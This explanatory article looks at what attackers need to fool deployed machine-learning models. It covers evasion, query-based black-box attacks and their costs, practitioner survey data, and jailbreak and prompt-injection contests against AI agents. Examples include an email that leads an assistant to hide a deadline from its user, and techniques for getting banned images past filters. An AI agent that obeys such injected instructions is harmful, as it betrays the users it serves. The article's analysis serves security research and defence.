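# What attackers need to carry out adversarial attacks on deployed AI models

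## What counts as an adversarial attack, and what does one require?

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine-learning model make a mistake by giving it an input altered for that purpose. The model is a program that sorts, scores or generates things using numbers, called weights, that a training procedure has fitted to a large set of examples. The rules it learns this way have gaps that an attacker can look for. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of such attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two well-known cases from research: black and white stickers that made a vision model misread road signs, and printed glasses frames that let the wearer evade a facial recognition system or pass for someone else.

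An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a model gets it wrong while it still serves the attacker's aim. A spammer who edits an email until it no longer advertises anything will get it past the filter but gain nothing, because the email no longer serves that aim.

Researchers showed in 2004 that they could construct adversarial inputs for simple spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found a general method that also worked on neural networks. Vassilev and colleagues count more than 11,000 works on the subject posted between 2021 and July 2024, and their taxonomy now covers chatbots and AI agents. They still consider it an open problem to build a model that resists these attacks and stays accurate.

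Researchers can fool most kinds of model in a laboratory. Whether anyone could fool a particular model used in a bank or hospital, and would bother to, depends on practical conditions that researchers usually take for granted in laboratory tests.

### The attacker's problem in numbers

Write f for the model, x for an input that it handles correctly, and d for the change. The attacker looks for a d such that

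f(x + d) ≠ f(x), with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖d‖ is the size of the change and ε is the budget, the largest size the attacker allows. Researchers measure size in several ways, such as the largest change to any single number in the input, the overall length of d, or how many numbers change. In a targeted attack, the attacker needs one particular wrong answer t, so d must satisfy f(x + d) = t, which is harder to achieve.

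Take a toy spam filter that looks at four features of an email, each on a scale from 0 to 1: how many links it has, how long it is, how many words about money it uses, and how closely it resembles the recipient's earlier correspondence. The filter multiplies these features by the weights 2, −1, 3 and −2, adds up the results, subtracts 1, and blocks the email if the score is zero or more. An email with the features (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5) scores

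2(0.6) − 1(0.4) + 3(0.5) − 2(0.5) − 1 = 0.3,

and the filter blocks it. Suppose the spammer can shift each feature by at most 0.05. The best move is to lower every feature that has a positive weight and raise every feature that has a negative one, so d = (−0.05, +0.05, −0.05, +0.05). The score falls by 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.4, to −0.1, and the email goes through. There are sixteen ways to move all four features up or down by 0.05, and this is the only one that works.

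The advantage of a well-chosen change over a random one grows with the number of features. If all n weights are the same size, a well-chosen change moves the score in proportion to n, whereas random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move it in proportion to the square root of n. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. Against a linear model, the well-chosen change therefore has about 388 times the effect of random noise, which is how a change too faint for a person to notice can flip an answer.

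Near any one input, a neural network behaves roughly like a linear model. An attacker can therefore use the gradient, a list of how fast the model's error rises as each input number rises, in place of the toy filter's weights. The Fast Gradient Sign Method, an early technique, takes one step of the kind described above. Projected Gradient Descent, which is later and stronger, takes many small steps and brings the result back within the budget after each one.

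In work on images, a small budget ε is a convenient stand-in for "a person would not notice", but it often fits badly elsewhere. An altered program still has to run, and Vassilev and colleagues report that methods carried over from images tend to produce program files or network traffic that could not exist. A fraudulent web page, on the other hand, can look visibly odd and still work for the attacker, as long as some victims type in their passwords. The definition in words is therefore the better one to use, since the formula is a special case of it.

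### Other attacks that go by the same name

The attack described so far is evasion, which changes the inputs to a trained model but not its training. Researchers also class several other attacks as adversarial, and these have quite different requirements. In the table, a query is one input that the attacker submits to the target model to observe its response.

| Attack | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs |
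|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input so that a finished model gets it wrong | A way to get the altered input to the model |
| Poisoning | Corrupts the training data, or the model itself, so that the finished model performs badly or misbehaves on cue | Influence over the data, the labels, the training code or the model file |
| Model extraction | Works out a model's design or weights from its answers, or builds a copy that behaves like it | Queries, usually many, with visible outputs |
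| Membership inference | Works out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data | The record, and usually the model's output for it |
| Jailbreak | Words a request so that a generative model produces what its developer meant it to refuse | An ordinary user's access |
| Indirect prompt injection | Hides instructions in content that a language model later reads on a user's behalf | Control over a web page, email or document that the model will read |

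In model extraction and membership inference, the attacker seeks information rather than trying to cause an error. Membership inference can be damaging by itself, for example when it reveals that someone's record was in training data from patients with a rare disease. Extraction is more often preparation for another attack, since an attacker with a good copy of a model can develop evasion attacks on the copy.

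Jailbreaks are closely related to evasion. Some come from the same gradient search, used here to find a string of text that makes a compliant answer likely. In indirect prompt injection, by contrast, the attacker is a third party who may never use the application, and the victim is often its user. The attack works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so text from a web page can act as a command.

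### How much the attacker can see

White-box access means the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. Against the toy filter, such an attacker can read the four weights and work out the attack on paper, without querying the filter. Vassilev and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data, but the gradient calculation needs only the model and the input.

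Black-box access means that the attacker can submit inputs and see outputs, but not the weights. The difficulty of the attack depends greatly on which outputs the attacker sees. If the toy filter returns its score, five queries are enough to find its weights: the original email, then four versions with one feature nudged in each. Dividing each change in the score by the size of the nudge gives one weight. A neural network takes more queries because its gradient varies from input to input. If the filter reveals only whether it blocked or delivered the email, most nudges produce no visible change. The attacker then has to find emails at the border between the two decisions and move along that border by trial and error.

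An attacker can still prepare an attack without seeing any output from the target model, which is called a no-box attack. The attacker usually works on a surrogate, a stand-in model that the attacker holds, and hopes for transfer, meaning that an example made on one model also succeeds on another.

Real products do not fall neatly into these levels. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a joint paper by academic and industry researchers, calls a system "closed" if its users can send inputs and see outputs but cannot inspect the code. Some closed systems also charge for use or cap the number of queries. The paper calls a system "invisible" if ordinary users may not know that a model has acted on them. Its example is a network monitor that sends alarms to an administrator, who may block a suspicious machine some time later or do nothing. An attacker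 on that network gets late feedback that is mixed up with the effects of other systems. Chatbots, which have spread widely since that paper, are near the other extreme because the output is the whole product. Access still varies among chatbots. According to the NIST taxonomy, a service may return only text, or also the probabilities that the model gave to the words.

"Black-box" can mean different things in different papers, so it helps to check how each one uses the term. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 88 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found the terminology inconsistent. The later NIST definition is still broad, covering both attackers with minimal knowledge of a system and attackers with none.

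### Three meanings of "system access"

"Access to the system" can mean at least three things. People who doubt that adversarial attacks are realistic often argue that the attacker would need access to the system, and that anyone with access could do something much worse, but they tend to mean a different kind of access in each claim.

An adversarial attack may require only the access of an ordinary user, such as someone who can upload a photograph, send an email to a filtered mailbox or type into a chatbot. This person can submit inputs and may see outputs without breaking into the system. Vassilev and colleagues consider attacks at this level the most practical because they rely on interfaces that exist for normal use.

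Access can also mean a foothold inside the organisation's network. Outsiders get one by conventional intrusion, using stolen credentials, software flaws, deception of staff or an insider. Employees already have something like it, which is why Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, separate access for a company's staff and clients from access for third parties. A foothold may let an attacker reach a model that no outsider can query, such as one that scores transactions internally. It may also make more sophisticated attacks pointless. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, point out that an intruder who reaches the training data or the model file can take it without having to infer anything from outputs.

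Finally, it can mean having the weights. An attacker can steal them but often doesn't need to, because developers publish the weights of many models for anyone to download, and a model that runs inside a phone app is stored on every user's phone. Breaking into a company's network doesn't guarantee getting the weights. If the company rents its model from a cloud provider, the intruder may find only the password for sending queries.

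Whether the sceptical argument holds depends on the kind of access an attack requires. It applies when the attacker needs the weights of a private model stored on a company's own server, because the attacker must first break in to get them, and a successful intruder has other options. The argument fails for attacks that work through the public interface, since an ordinary user of a photo service, for example, cannot read the company's database.

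Even when a paper reports that a white-box attack succeeds almost every time, that success rate does not measure the danger to a product whose weights no outsider holds. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test systems and defences against a worst-case opponent. That is a sound reason, but such tests show little about who could carry out the attack. An attacker who has the weights must still get the finished example to the model, so Bitton and colleagues list the ability to query the target among the requirements for white-box evasion too.

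### Four conditions

What an evasion attack requires in practice comes down to four conditions.

The attacker needs a way to get the altered input to the model intact. Sometimes this takes no digital access, as when the attacker puts an object in front of a camera. But an input that the system accepts may never reach the model. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of network intrusion detectors, which commonly route traffic that matches a known attack signature down a separate path that uses no machine learning.

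An attacker needs a way to learn how the model behaves. They can learn this from the model's weights, its output scores, its decisions or a surrogate model, though these sources take very different amounts of effort to use. An attacker who lacks one source may still be able to attack using another.

A model's wrong answer is useful to an attacker only if it leads to something the attacker wants, such as a payment that goes through or a malicious file that opens. Grosse and colleagues state that attacks happen only if the benefit exceeds the cost. Much laboratory work leaves out this condition and counts an attack as successful when, for example, a model labels a photograph of a cat as a dog, whether or not anyone benefits.

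One requirement is that the attacker has no easier way to reach the same goal, so alternatives have to be compared for a specific goal. Conventional intrusion is an alternative to evasion if the attacker wants a company's customer records, and it is probably the better choice. It is much less of an alternative if the attacker wants a thousand strangers to read an advertisement.

The spammer with the toy filter easily meets the first three conditions. The spammer can submit an input by sending an email, see which messages get through by checking their own mailbox with the same provider, and earn money from delivered advertisements. The fourth condition is doubtful, because rewriting the message by hand a few times, or sending it from a new address, may be easier than calculating how to change it.

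## Does an attacker need to break in before seeing a model's outputs?

An attacker can often see a model's outputs without breaking in. Many models respond to anyone who uses the product, and an attacker can sign up for it. Other models process material from outside but show their outputs only to staff, so an attacker can send an input without learning the result. Some models take no input that an outsider can influence, so an attack on them has to start with a break-in.

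### What 271 practitioners reported

The best evidence on how common these arrangements are comes from a survey by Grosse and colleagues of people working on AI models in industry. They recruited participants between 21 April and 6 July 2023 through personal contacts, LinkedIn, Twitter and online groups for machine-learning engineers. In total, 271 people answered at least part of the anonymous, 43-question questionnaire. About a third worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees, and 28% at companies with more than 1,000. Healthcare, cybersecurity and the car industry were well represented.

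Each respondent picked one project and answered questions about what third parties could access. The table gives the most common combinations, as shares of all 271 respondents.

| Share | Submit inputs | See outputs | Get the weights | Get the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32.8% | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 25.1% | No | No | No | No |
| 7.4% | Yes | No | No | No |
| 2.6% | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
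| 1.8% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1.8% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Another 25.1% left at least one of the four questions blank (coincidentally the same share as those reporting no outside access), and the remaining few per cent gave rarer combinations of answers. In 39% of the whole sample, outsiders could both submit inputs and see outputs without breaking into anything. Among respondents who answered all four questions, that share was about 52%, and about a third described a model that was closed to outsiders.

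Grosse and colleagues then matched the answers to the requirements of particular attacks. The conditions for black-box evasion held in 34.6% of cases, and those for white-box evasion, which also requires the weights, held in 4.1%. These are shares of models that an attacker could reach, and they do not measure how many of those models an attack would fool.

The researchers also asked how many outputs a third party could obtain over the whole time the model was available. Of the respondents, 36.5% said none, about 15.5% allowed fewer than 100, and about the same share set no limit. Another 4.8% allowed 100 to 1,000 queries, 7.4% allowed 1,000 to 100,000, and 1.1% allowed more than that. The other 19.1% did not answer. Grosse and colleagues calculate from this that an attack needing fewer than 100 queries could target between 28.8% and 44.4% of the models. The lower figure includes only models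 that allow at least 100 queries, while the higher one adds those with a limit below 100, some of which may allow too few for the attack.

Grosse and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the access a company gave to its models and its staff's knowledge of security, or of AI security in particular. Company size made no measurable difference either. They suggest that the business model, application or industry may explain access better. This seems plausible, since a translation service, for example, has to show customers its translations.

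### How far the survey can be trusted

Respondents described their own systems, so they could report only the access routes they knew about. Grosse and colleagues put their margin of error at around 6%, but that calculation assumes a random sample, and they recruited English speakers through contacts and social media, mostly in Europe and North America. The share of models that outsiders could query is also 39.5% in one tabulation and 44.4% in another, so small differences between the figures mean little.

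Two features of the survey's design probably make models look more closed than they are. First, Grosse and colleagues did not count clients as third parties, so a respondent whose company sells accounts to anyone who pays could fairly have ticked "under access control", even though an attacker can buy an account too. Second, about 36% of respondents were still evaluating, developing or deploying their models. An unreleased model has no outside users yet, which is weak evidence of how open it will be later.

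The survey is also more than three years old. Grosse and colleagues did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so they largely missed the chatbots and agents that companies have since built on rented language models. Those products show their output to users by design, and a repeat of the survey today would probably find more open models. No later survey appears to have asked people who build models the same questions about access. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) asked chatbot users in the UK which other programs their chatbots could reach, but this concerns the users' habits.

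### How outputs reach outsiders

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by an American non-profit, describes several routes to a model. An attacker may go through a public programming interface, a product that uses the model, the computer system that hosts it, or the physical surroundings it collects data from. Normally, only going through the host system requires a break-in.

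In the simplest case, a developer sells access to a model through a public programming interface, and the attacker pays by the query to send inputs and see the outputs. The attacker doesn't have to use the target company's interface. Many applications run on the same few rented models, and MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* points out that they therefore share the same weaknesses. An attacker can open an account with the model's supplier and look for weaknesses there before attacking the application, and the company that runs the application won't see this testing. Some of what the attacker finds will fail against the application, which may add its own instructions and filters, but the attacker will still have a good idea of what to try.

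Other products don't report a model's decision, but users can infer it from what happens next. The spammer who checks a mailbox with the same provider relies on this, although a filter that considers the recipient's earlier correspondence may treat the victim's mailbox differently. Similarly, an online shopper learns something about a fraud check when the shop accepts or refuses a card, though the bank may have refused it for reasons unrelated to the model. Sometimes a product reveals more than its makers intended. MITRE's *AI-Enabled Product or Service* warns that logs or metadata may reveal details of the model or its conclusions.

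Attackers can also buy a copy of a product that contains the model. If an antivirus program runs entirely on the customer's computer, a criminal who buys one licence can disconnect that computer from the internet and test thousands of versions of a malicious file. The vendor will have no record of these tests and will find it hard to limit them. The vendor regains some control if the program sends files to its servers for further checks. Similarly, an attacker can take home a car or a security camera and test it on as many altered objects as they like.

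When a model ships inside a phone app, an attacker may get its stored weights as well as its outputs. Researchers have extracted models from Android apps and attacked them. Developers can try to prevent this by encrypting the model file or keeping the model on a server.

Some interfaces are open by mistake. Ollama is a free program for running language models on one's own computer, and it has no built-in password check. A standard installation accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. The official package for Docker, a system for running software in ready-made bundles, also accepts requests from other computers on the network, and many tutorials tell users to change the standard installation to do the same. Without a firewall, anyone on the internet can then use the model.

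Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet for such servers every day from February 2025 to February 2026. They found 152,137 addresses over the year, with 10,473 live on the first day and 16,059 on the last. These figures can't be read as a number of careless companies, because about a quarter of the addresses turned up on only one day, a machine can change its address, and some of the servers presumably belong to hobbyists. Xu and colleagues requested only a list of models and a version number from each server, so they did not test what it would answer. Still, about a tenth of the addresses were visible on 90 days or more. The interface also accepts commands to create, copy and delete models, so a stranger may be able to do much more than ask questions. If the owner of one of these servers had taken part in the Grosse survey, they would probably have sincerely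 answered that third parties had no access.

IBM's annual studies of data breaches suggest that access controls on AI are often weak. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), 97% of the organisations that had an AI-related breach in IBM's 2025 study lacked access controls on their AI systems. That figure covers only organisations that had such a breach, so it doesn't show how many others also lack these controls. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) reports that in IBM's next study, incidents involving an organisation's own AI models rose from 13% to 21% of all breaches. Neither figure separates attackers who used a model's normal interface from those who broke in through the network.

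### What ordinary access has been enough for

For a month in March and April 2025, the company Gray Swan AI ran a public contest in which participants tried to make AI agents break their rules. An agent here is a language model that can use tools, such as a patient database or a payment system. The UK AI Security Institute and several large AI developers sponsored the contest, with $171,800 in prizes.

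*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the organisers' paper, reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 participants against 22 models in 44 scenarios. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The paper reports a higher success rate, 12.7%, because the organisers divided by user sessions instead of single attempts. On that measure, attacks typed straight into the chat succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect prompt injections 27.1%. Participants succeeded at least once against every model on every kind of misbehaviour that the organisers tested.

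Participants had roughly the same access as a customer. They typed into a web page, read the agent's replies and tried again, without knowing which model they were talking to. In one example from the paper, a user gets a medical assistant to look up another patient's records and disclose them. The user cannot read the hospital's database but can talk to an agent that can. When a company connects a model to its internal systems, ordinary access to the model may give an attacker some of what used to require breaking into the network.

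The totals are limited evidence about real attacks. The organisers simulated the tools and the data, so no real records leaked. They also gave each participant a defined goal and quick feedback on whether an attack had worked. A real attacker may not get that feedback. The attacks were jailbreaks and prompt injections, so the success rates don't measure how easily someone could get a fraudulent payment past a conventional classifier.

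The models from that contest are now old. A follow-up covered newer ones, including the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families, though many of these now have successors too. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 27.1% from 2025, because the follow-up used different scenarios and divided by attempts instead of sessions. In most scenarios the agent's final reply also had to show no sign of the attack, which made success harder. Agents may have become much safer, but the lower rates don't establish that. In both contests, every model failed at least some of the time against people with no special access.

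### Models that show outsiders little or nothing

Companies run many models that customers never interact with. For these models, it helps to consider separately who can supply inputs and who can see the outputs.

A model that screens CVs takes input from anyone who applies for a job, but applicants learn very little about its output. A rejection may arrive weeks later or not at all, and a recruiter may have made the decision without looking at the model's score. Sending more CVs under other names would reveal more, but only as fast as the hiring process moves. A model that checks invoices gives slightly better feedback, because the payment either arrives or doesn't. However, a supplier who tests it with false invoices is committing fraud under its company's name. In the Grosse survey, 7.4% of respondents described this sort of arrangement, in which third parties can submit inputs but can't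 see the outputs.

An assistant that sorts a company's email is a more worrying example, since anyone can write to it. In one scenario from Dziemian and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent messages. One email looks like marketing but contains an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. The sender sees nothing, whether or not the attack works.

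Contest participants had a much easier task than that sender would. They could read the conversation up to the point where their text was inserted, they knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and they could watch the agent respond. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would first have to find out details such as the tool names or the target email's identifier, and they treat their results as an upper bound for single-exchange attacks. Hidden outputs make the attacker's work harder, but an attacker can still try without breaking in. If the assistant can also send messages, an attacker might use indirect prompt injection to gain access to the company's information and have it sent out.

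Some of the missing knowledge may be public. MITRE notes that companies and their employees often blog about how they use AI internally, including the underlying technology. It rates attackers' use of these posts only as "feasible", while it marks some other techniques as demonstrated or realised, so attackers may not do this often. But if a post names a commercial CV screener, an attacker may be able to get an account with the same vendor and see the outputs there.

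The sceptics are right that a break-in is necessary when a model reads only internal data. For example, if a model predicts machine failures from a factory's own sensors, an outsider would have to get into the network or recruit an employee before submitting any input. Someone who had managed that could probably change the maintenance schedule directly.

Fewer models belong in this group than it may seem, because outsiders can write data that a company stores on its own servers. A bank's fraud model may read only the bank's own ledger, but customers make the transactions. A web server's logs may also include text that a visitor's browser sends, and the organisers of the 2025 contest give malicious log entries as an example of indirect prompt injection. An agent that reads such an entry while looking for faults might change file permissions across the whole system. To find out whether a model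 is internal, a company has to trace each piece of the model's input back to the people who can write it.

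## How many queries does an attack take, and what do they cost?

An outsider who attacks an image classifier through its normal interface usually needs between a hundred and several thousand queries for each altered image. Building a copy of the model first can take millions of queries. Delays, account bans, and the differences between research models and real services usually hinder attackers more than the price of the queries. Nearly all the careful query counts come from image classifiers, so they are a rough guide at best for fraud models or chatbots.

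### Estimating a gradient from scores

Suppose a model returns a score s(x), such as the probability it gives to the label the attacker wants to avoid. Nudging one number at a time took five queries against the toy spam filter, but getting one gradient this way for a 224 by 224 pixel photograph would take 150,529. Attackers therefore nudge all the numbers at once, in random directions.

A direction u is a list with one entry for each number in the input. The attacker submits x + δu and x − δu, where δ is a small step, and divides the difference between the two scores by 2δ. The result is the slope of the score along u. After doing this for n random directions, the attacker multiplies each direction by its slope and takes the average:

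g = (1/n) Σ [(s(x + δuᵢ) − s(x − δuᵢ)) / 2δ] uᵢ

The toy filter's weights are 2, −1, 3 and −2. Its slopes along three random directions, (1, −1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1, −1), are 4, 6 and 4. Multiplying each direction by its slope and averaging the results gives about (2, −0.7, 4.7, −2). This has the right sign for every weight, and the spammer needs only the signs. The estimate takes six queries, so it doesn't reduce the number of queries when there are only four features. But an attacker working on an image can also stop after a few dozen directions and use a rough estimate.

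The attacker then changes the image slightly in the direction that lowers the score, brings it back within the budget if necessary, and estimates the gradient again. Most attacks search only a limited set of patterns instead of treating every pixel separately, which gives a better estimate from few queries.

Some score-based attacks don't estimate the gradient. SimBA, introduced by Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, picks a random pattern, tries adding it to the image or subtracting it, and keeps the change if the score moves in the attacker's favor. It takes fewer than 20 lines of code.

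### Finding the boundary from decisions alone

Suppose an attacker wants a photo platform to accept a banned picture, but can see only whether the platform's filter accepts or blocks each upload. The attacker learns nothing from small changes to the banned picture, so they start with a harmless picture that the filter accepts and gradually make it more like the banned one.

The first query is a half-and-half blend of the two pictures. If the filter accepts it, the boundary between the two decisions lies nearer the banned picture, and if not, nearer the harmless one. Each further query halves the remaining range, so ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance between the two pictures.

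At the boundary, small nudges change the filter's decision. The attacker submits n versions of the blend, each with a different small nudge uᵢ, and records zᵢ = +1 if the filter accepts it and −1 if the filter blocks it. The average (1/n) Σ zᵢuᵢ points away from the boundary, into the region the filter accepts. The attacker takes a step in that direction, then blends towards the banned picture again until reaching the boundary at a new point, usually closer to the banned picture than the last. After enough rounds, the blend looks like the banned picture to a person, but the filter still accepts it.

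*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) counts the queries used by several decision-based attacks on ResNet-50, a standard research classifier. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reduce the change in the image to a set size. For the first four rows, that size is equivalent to shifting every pixel value by about 7 brightness levels out of 255. For the last two, no pixel value may shift by more than 8 levels. A "flagged" query is one that the model puts in the class the attacker is trying to escape.

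| Attack | Limit on the change | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Overall length | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary Attack | Overall length | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | Overall length | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | Overall length | 1,752 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump | Largest single change | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| RayS | Largest single change | 328 | 244 |

HopSkipJump is the method described above. RayS moves every number in the image up or down by the same amount and searches for a good pattern of ups and downs by flipping whole rectangles at a time. This leaves far fewer possibilities to try.

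These attacks succeed if the model gives any wrong answer. Getting one particular wrong answer from decisions alone is much harder. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, reports that the best decision-only attack succeeded 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, while attacks that saw the full list of scores succeeded almost every time. Hiding the scores therefore slows an attacker a great deal, but it doesn't stop one who would accept any wrong answer.

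### What 2,000 queries cost

A score-based attack that uses 25 random directions per step, with two queries for each direction, would need 50 queries per step and 2,000 over 40 steps. This total is realistic, since Square Attack, a well-known score-based method, averaged 2,317 queries in one comparison by Suya and colleagues.

Large cloud providers charge roughly $1 for every 1,000 images they label, so the attack costs about $2. Prices differ between providers and features, but even at ten times that rate the attack would cost about $20.

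Time matters more. *Distributed Black-box Attack* (Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström, 2022) reports that a cloud service typically takes between half a second and two seconds to answer a query. Sent one at a time, 2,000 queries would take between 17 and 67 minutes. But the 50 queries within a step don't depend on each other, so an attacker can send them together. When Wu and colleagues sent 20 queries at once to Google Cloud Vision, Google's image-labelling service, the answers came back in about 1.1 seconds. At that pace the whole attack would take about two minutes. Imagga, a smaller service, took 22 seconds to answer 20 queries, about as long as if it had handled them one at a time.

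A limit of 100 queries, which is within the range some practitioners in the Grosse survey reported, would stop this attack after two of its 40 steps. If the limit resets daily, the attack takes 20 days. If it applies per account, the attacker needs 20 accounts, and the cost depends on the kind of account. A bank account in a real person's name is harder to replace than a free email address.

### Do laboratory counts hold for real services?

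Researchers have often reported success rates over 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. In *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2025) argue that these figures overstate the threat to cloud services. Most researchers tested their attacks on a model running on their own computer, and several gave the attacker advantages that no outsider would have.

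One mistake researchers make is to add the attacker's change directly to the numbers that enter the model. Customers usually send a cloud service a compressed file, often a JPEG, and JPEG compression discards faint detail, which can include some of the attacker's change.

Another mistake is to alter the image after resizing it. A service shrinks a large photograph to the size its model expects, which an outsider may not know. An attacker who has to alter the full-size photograph has much more to search, because a 12-megapixel photograph contains 36 million numbers, about 240 times as many as the small version. Common resizing methods also skip some pixels entirely, so many of those numbers have no effect, and any query used to test them is wasted.

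Finally, some attack programs send pixel values below 0 or above 255 while estimating gradients. A real service would reject such images.

Wu and colleagues ran three score-based attacks against local models and a cloud service, using 1,000 images. They allowed at most 1,000 queries per image and changed no pixel value by more than 5% of its range. SimBA succeeded only about 5% of the time on both the local models and the cloud service. Square Attack succeeded less often and used more queries against the cloud service than against the local models. The Bandits attack, which estimates gradients, did much worse against the cloud service. In another experiment, tests on 100 images took 120 hours, although sending queries for many images at once cut the attack time to about a fifth.

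The researchers built the cloud service used in these success-rate tests themselves, running three old, public models on Microsoft's cloud. They used Google's and Imagga's services to measure response times. The experiment is good evidence that compression and resizing make attacks harder, but it doesn't measure how well any commercial product resists them.

Other researchers had already attacked commercial products with some success. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), and Guo and colleagues did so a year later. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) describes another attack on the same service that used surrogate models and took about 400 queries. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) reports success rates near 100% against image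 detectors from Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Baidu and Alibaba, using little more than ordinary image processing. Some of these attacks were small demonstrations, and the providers have had seven years or more to replace the models, but the results show that putting a model behind a real interface does not guarantee its safety.

In a more recent and more careful test, Debenedetti and colleagues attacked a commercial detector of sexual images using 200 pictures. The service accepted only ordinary images with whole-number pixel values. The detector was much harder to fool than their research models. RayS and a modified version of it needed changes of up to 32 brightness levels, four times the usual laboratory limit. People could notice those changes, but the pictures still showed the same things, which is good enough for someone who only wants to get a picture past a filter. The modified version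 needed a median of 79 flagged queries to do this.

In their review, Suya and colleagues also found cases where researchers underestimated an attacker. One paper compared a new attack that used four surrogate models with Square Attack, which used none. The new attack averaged 1,242 queries and Square Attack averaged 2,317. The reviewers then gave Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could think of. They first tried examples prepared on the surrogates, and queried the target further only when those failed. The average fell to 117 queries, with a success rate of 100%. That average probably hides a wide spread, since an image that works on the first try takes almost no queries and a harder one may still take thousands.

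Suya and colleagues also point out that many tests are too easy to show which attacks are better. Almost any attack succeeds nearly 100% of the time if the target has no defences and any wrong answer counts. Researchers have largely neglected attacks on models that return scores for only the top few labels, although commercial services most often give this kind of output. Suya and colleagues found only one attack designed for this case. They built a better one, but it still usually did worse than an attack that used only the top label. Better attacks probably exist, because having more information can't make the problem harder.

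A published query count could be too low for a real service because the researchers skipped compression and resizing, or too high because a real attacker would have used surrogates. When both apply, it's hard to tell which error is larger without testing the service itself.

### When a query can cost an account

A simple count treats all queries as equally expensive. That is reasonable if the attacker pays a fixed fee for each one. It is misleading for a photo platform, where a harmless upload costs nothing and a banned picture may cost the attacker the account. Debenedetti and colleagues write the cost of an attack as

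cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

where c₀ is the small cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of one that the filter blocks. In every attack in the table above, at least half the queries were flagged. An attacker who searches along the boundary will inevitably land on the wrong side of it about half the time.

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (*Rewriting the Budget*, 2025) work through an example using the rules of the social network X. An account can post up to 2,400 times a day, but they estimate that X suspends it after about 5 to 10 banned pictures. If half the attacker's posts are flagged, the account lasts about 20 posts. Getting one picture through with HopSkipJump, which takes 953 flagged queries, would use up about 95 accounts.

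An attacker can have fewer queries flagged by searching in steps from the harmless picture, though this takes more queries in total. The search for the boundary described earlier takes ten queries, of which about five are flagged. The attacker could instead move from the harmless picture towards the banned one in a thousand tiny steps, stopping at the first blocked upload. This may take up to 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. A compromise is to divide the path into about 32 large steps, take them until the filter blocks one, and then cover that last stretch again in small steps. This takes at most about 63 queries, of which two are flagged.

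Debenedetti and colleagues used this idea to cut flagged queries in RayS by more than half, though the attack made two to three times as many queries overall. Against the commercial detector, it made 79 flagged queries, compared with 172 for ordinary RayS. If each account allows ten violations, an attacker needs 8 accounts instead of 18. The idea works much less well for HopSkipJump, where the cautious version needed at least 350 times as many harmless queries to avoid about a third of the flagged ones.

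Harmless queries also add to the cost of an attack. Salmani and colleagues calculate that such an attack can make about a million of them for every 100 flagged ones. On X, the flagged queries would use up 10 accounts, but posting the million harmless ones would take about 400 because of the daily limit.

Salmani and colleagues' method balances the two costs. If a flagged query costs nine times as much as a harmless one, the attacker tests a point a tenth of the way along the remaining stretch from the safe side, instead of halfway. The attacker also estimates gradients from a point slightly inside the accepted region, so that fewer of the nudged images get blocked, and gives the blocked ones more weight. When flagged queries were a thousand times as expensive as harmless ones, these changes roughly halved the alteration that HopSkipJump needed for the same total cost. Salmani and colleagues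 tested this on research models without risking a real account, so the X figures are illustrations.

The penalty for a flagged query also depends on where the attacker tests images. The commercial detector's supplier sells it to customers who expect to submit sexual images, so it charges the same for a flagged query as for any other. If a platform rents this detector, an attacker may be able to make all the flagged queries through the supplier and risk a platform account only when submitting the finished image.

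### Rate limits and detectors that remember

A rate limit works against attackers who need many queries and can't easily get more accounts. Attackers can adapt by buying accounts, spreading the work over weeks, or switching to a method that needs fewer queries. An average of 117 queries is not far above a limit of 100, and some images will need far fewer. A strict limit is therefore more reliable at stopping the simple attacks described at the start of this section than at protecting the model from attacks in general.

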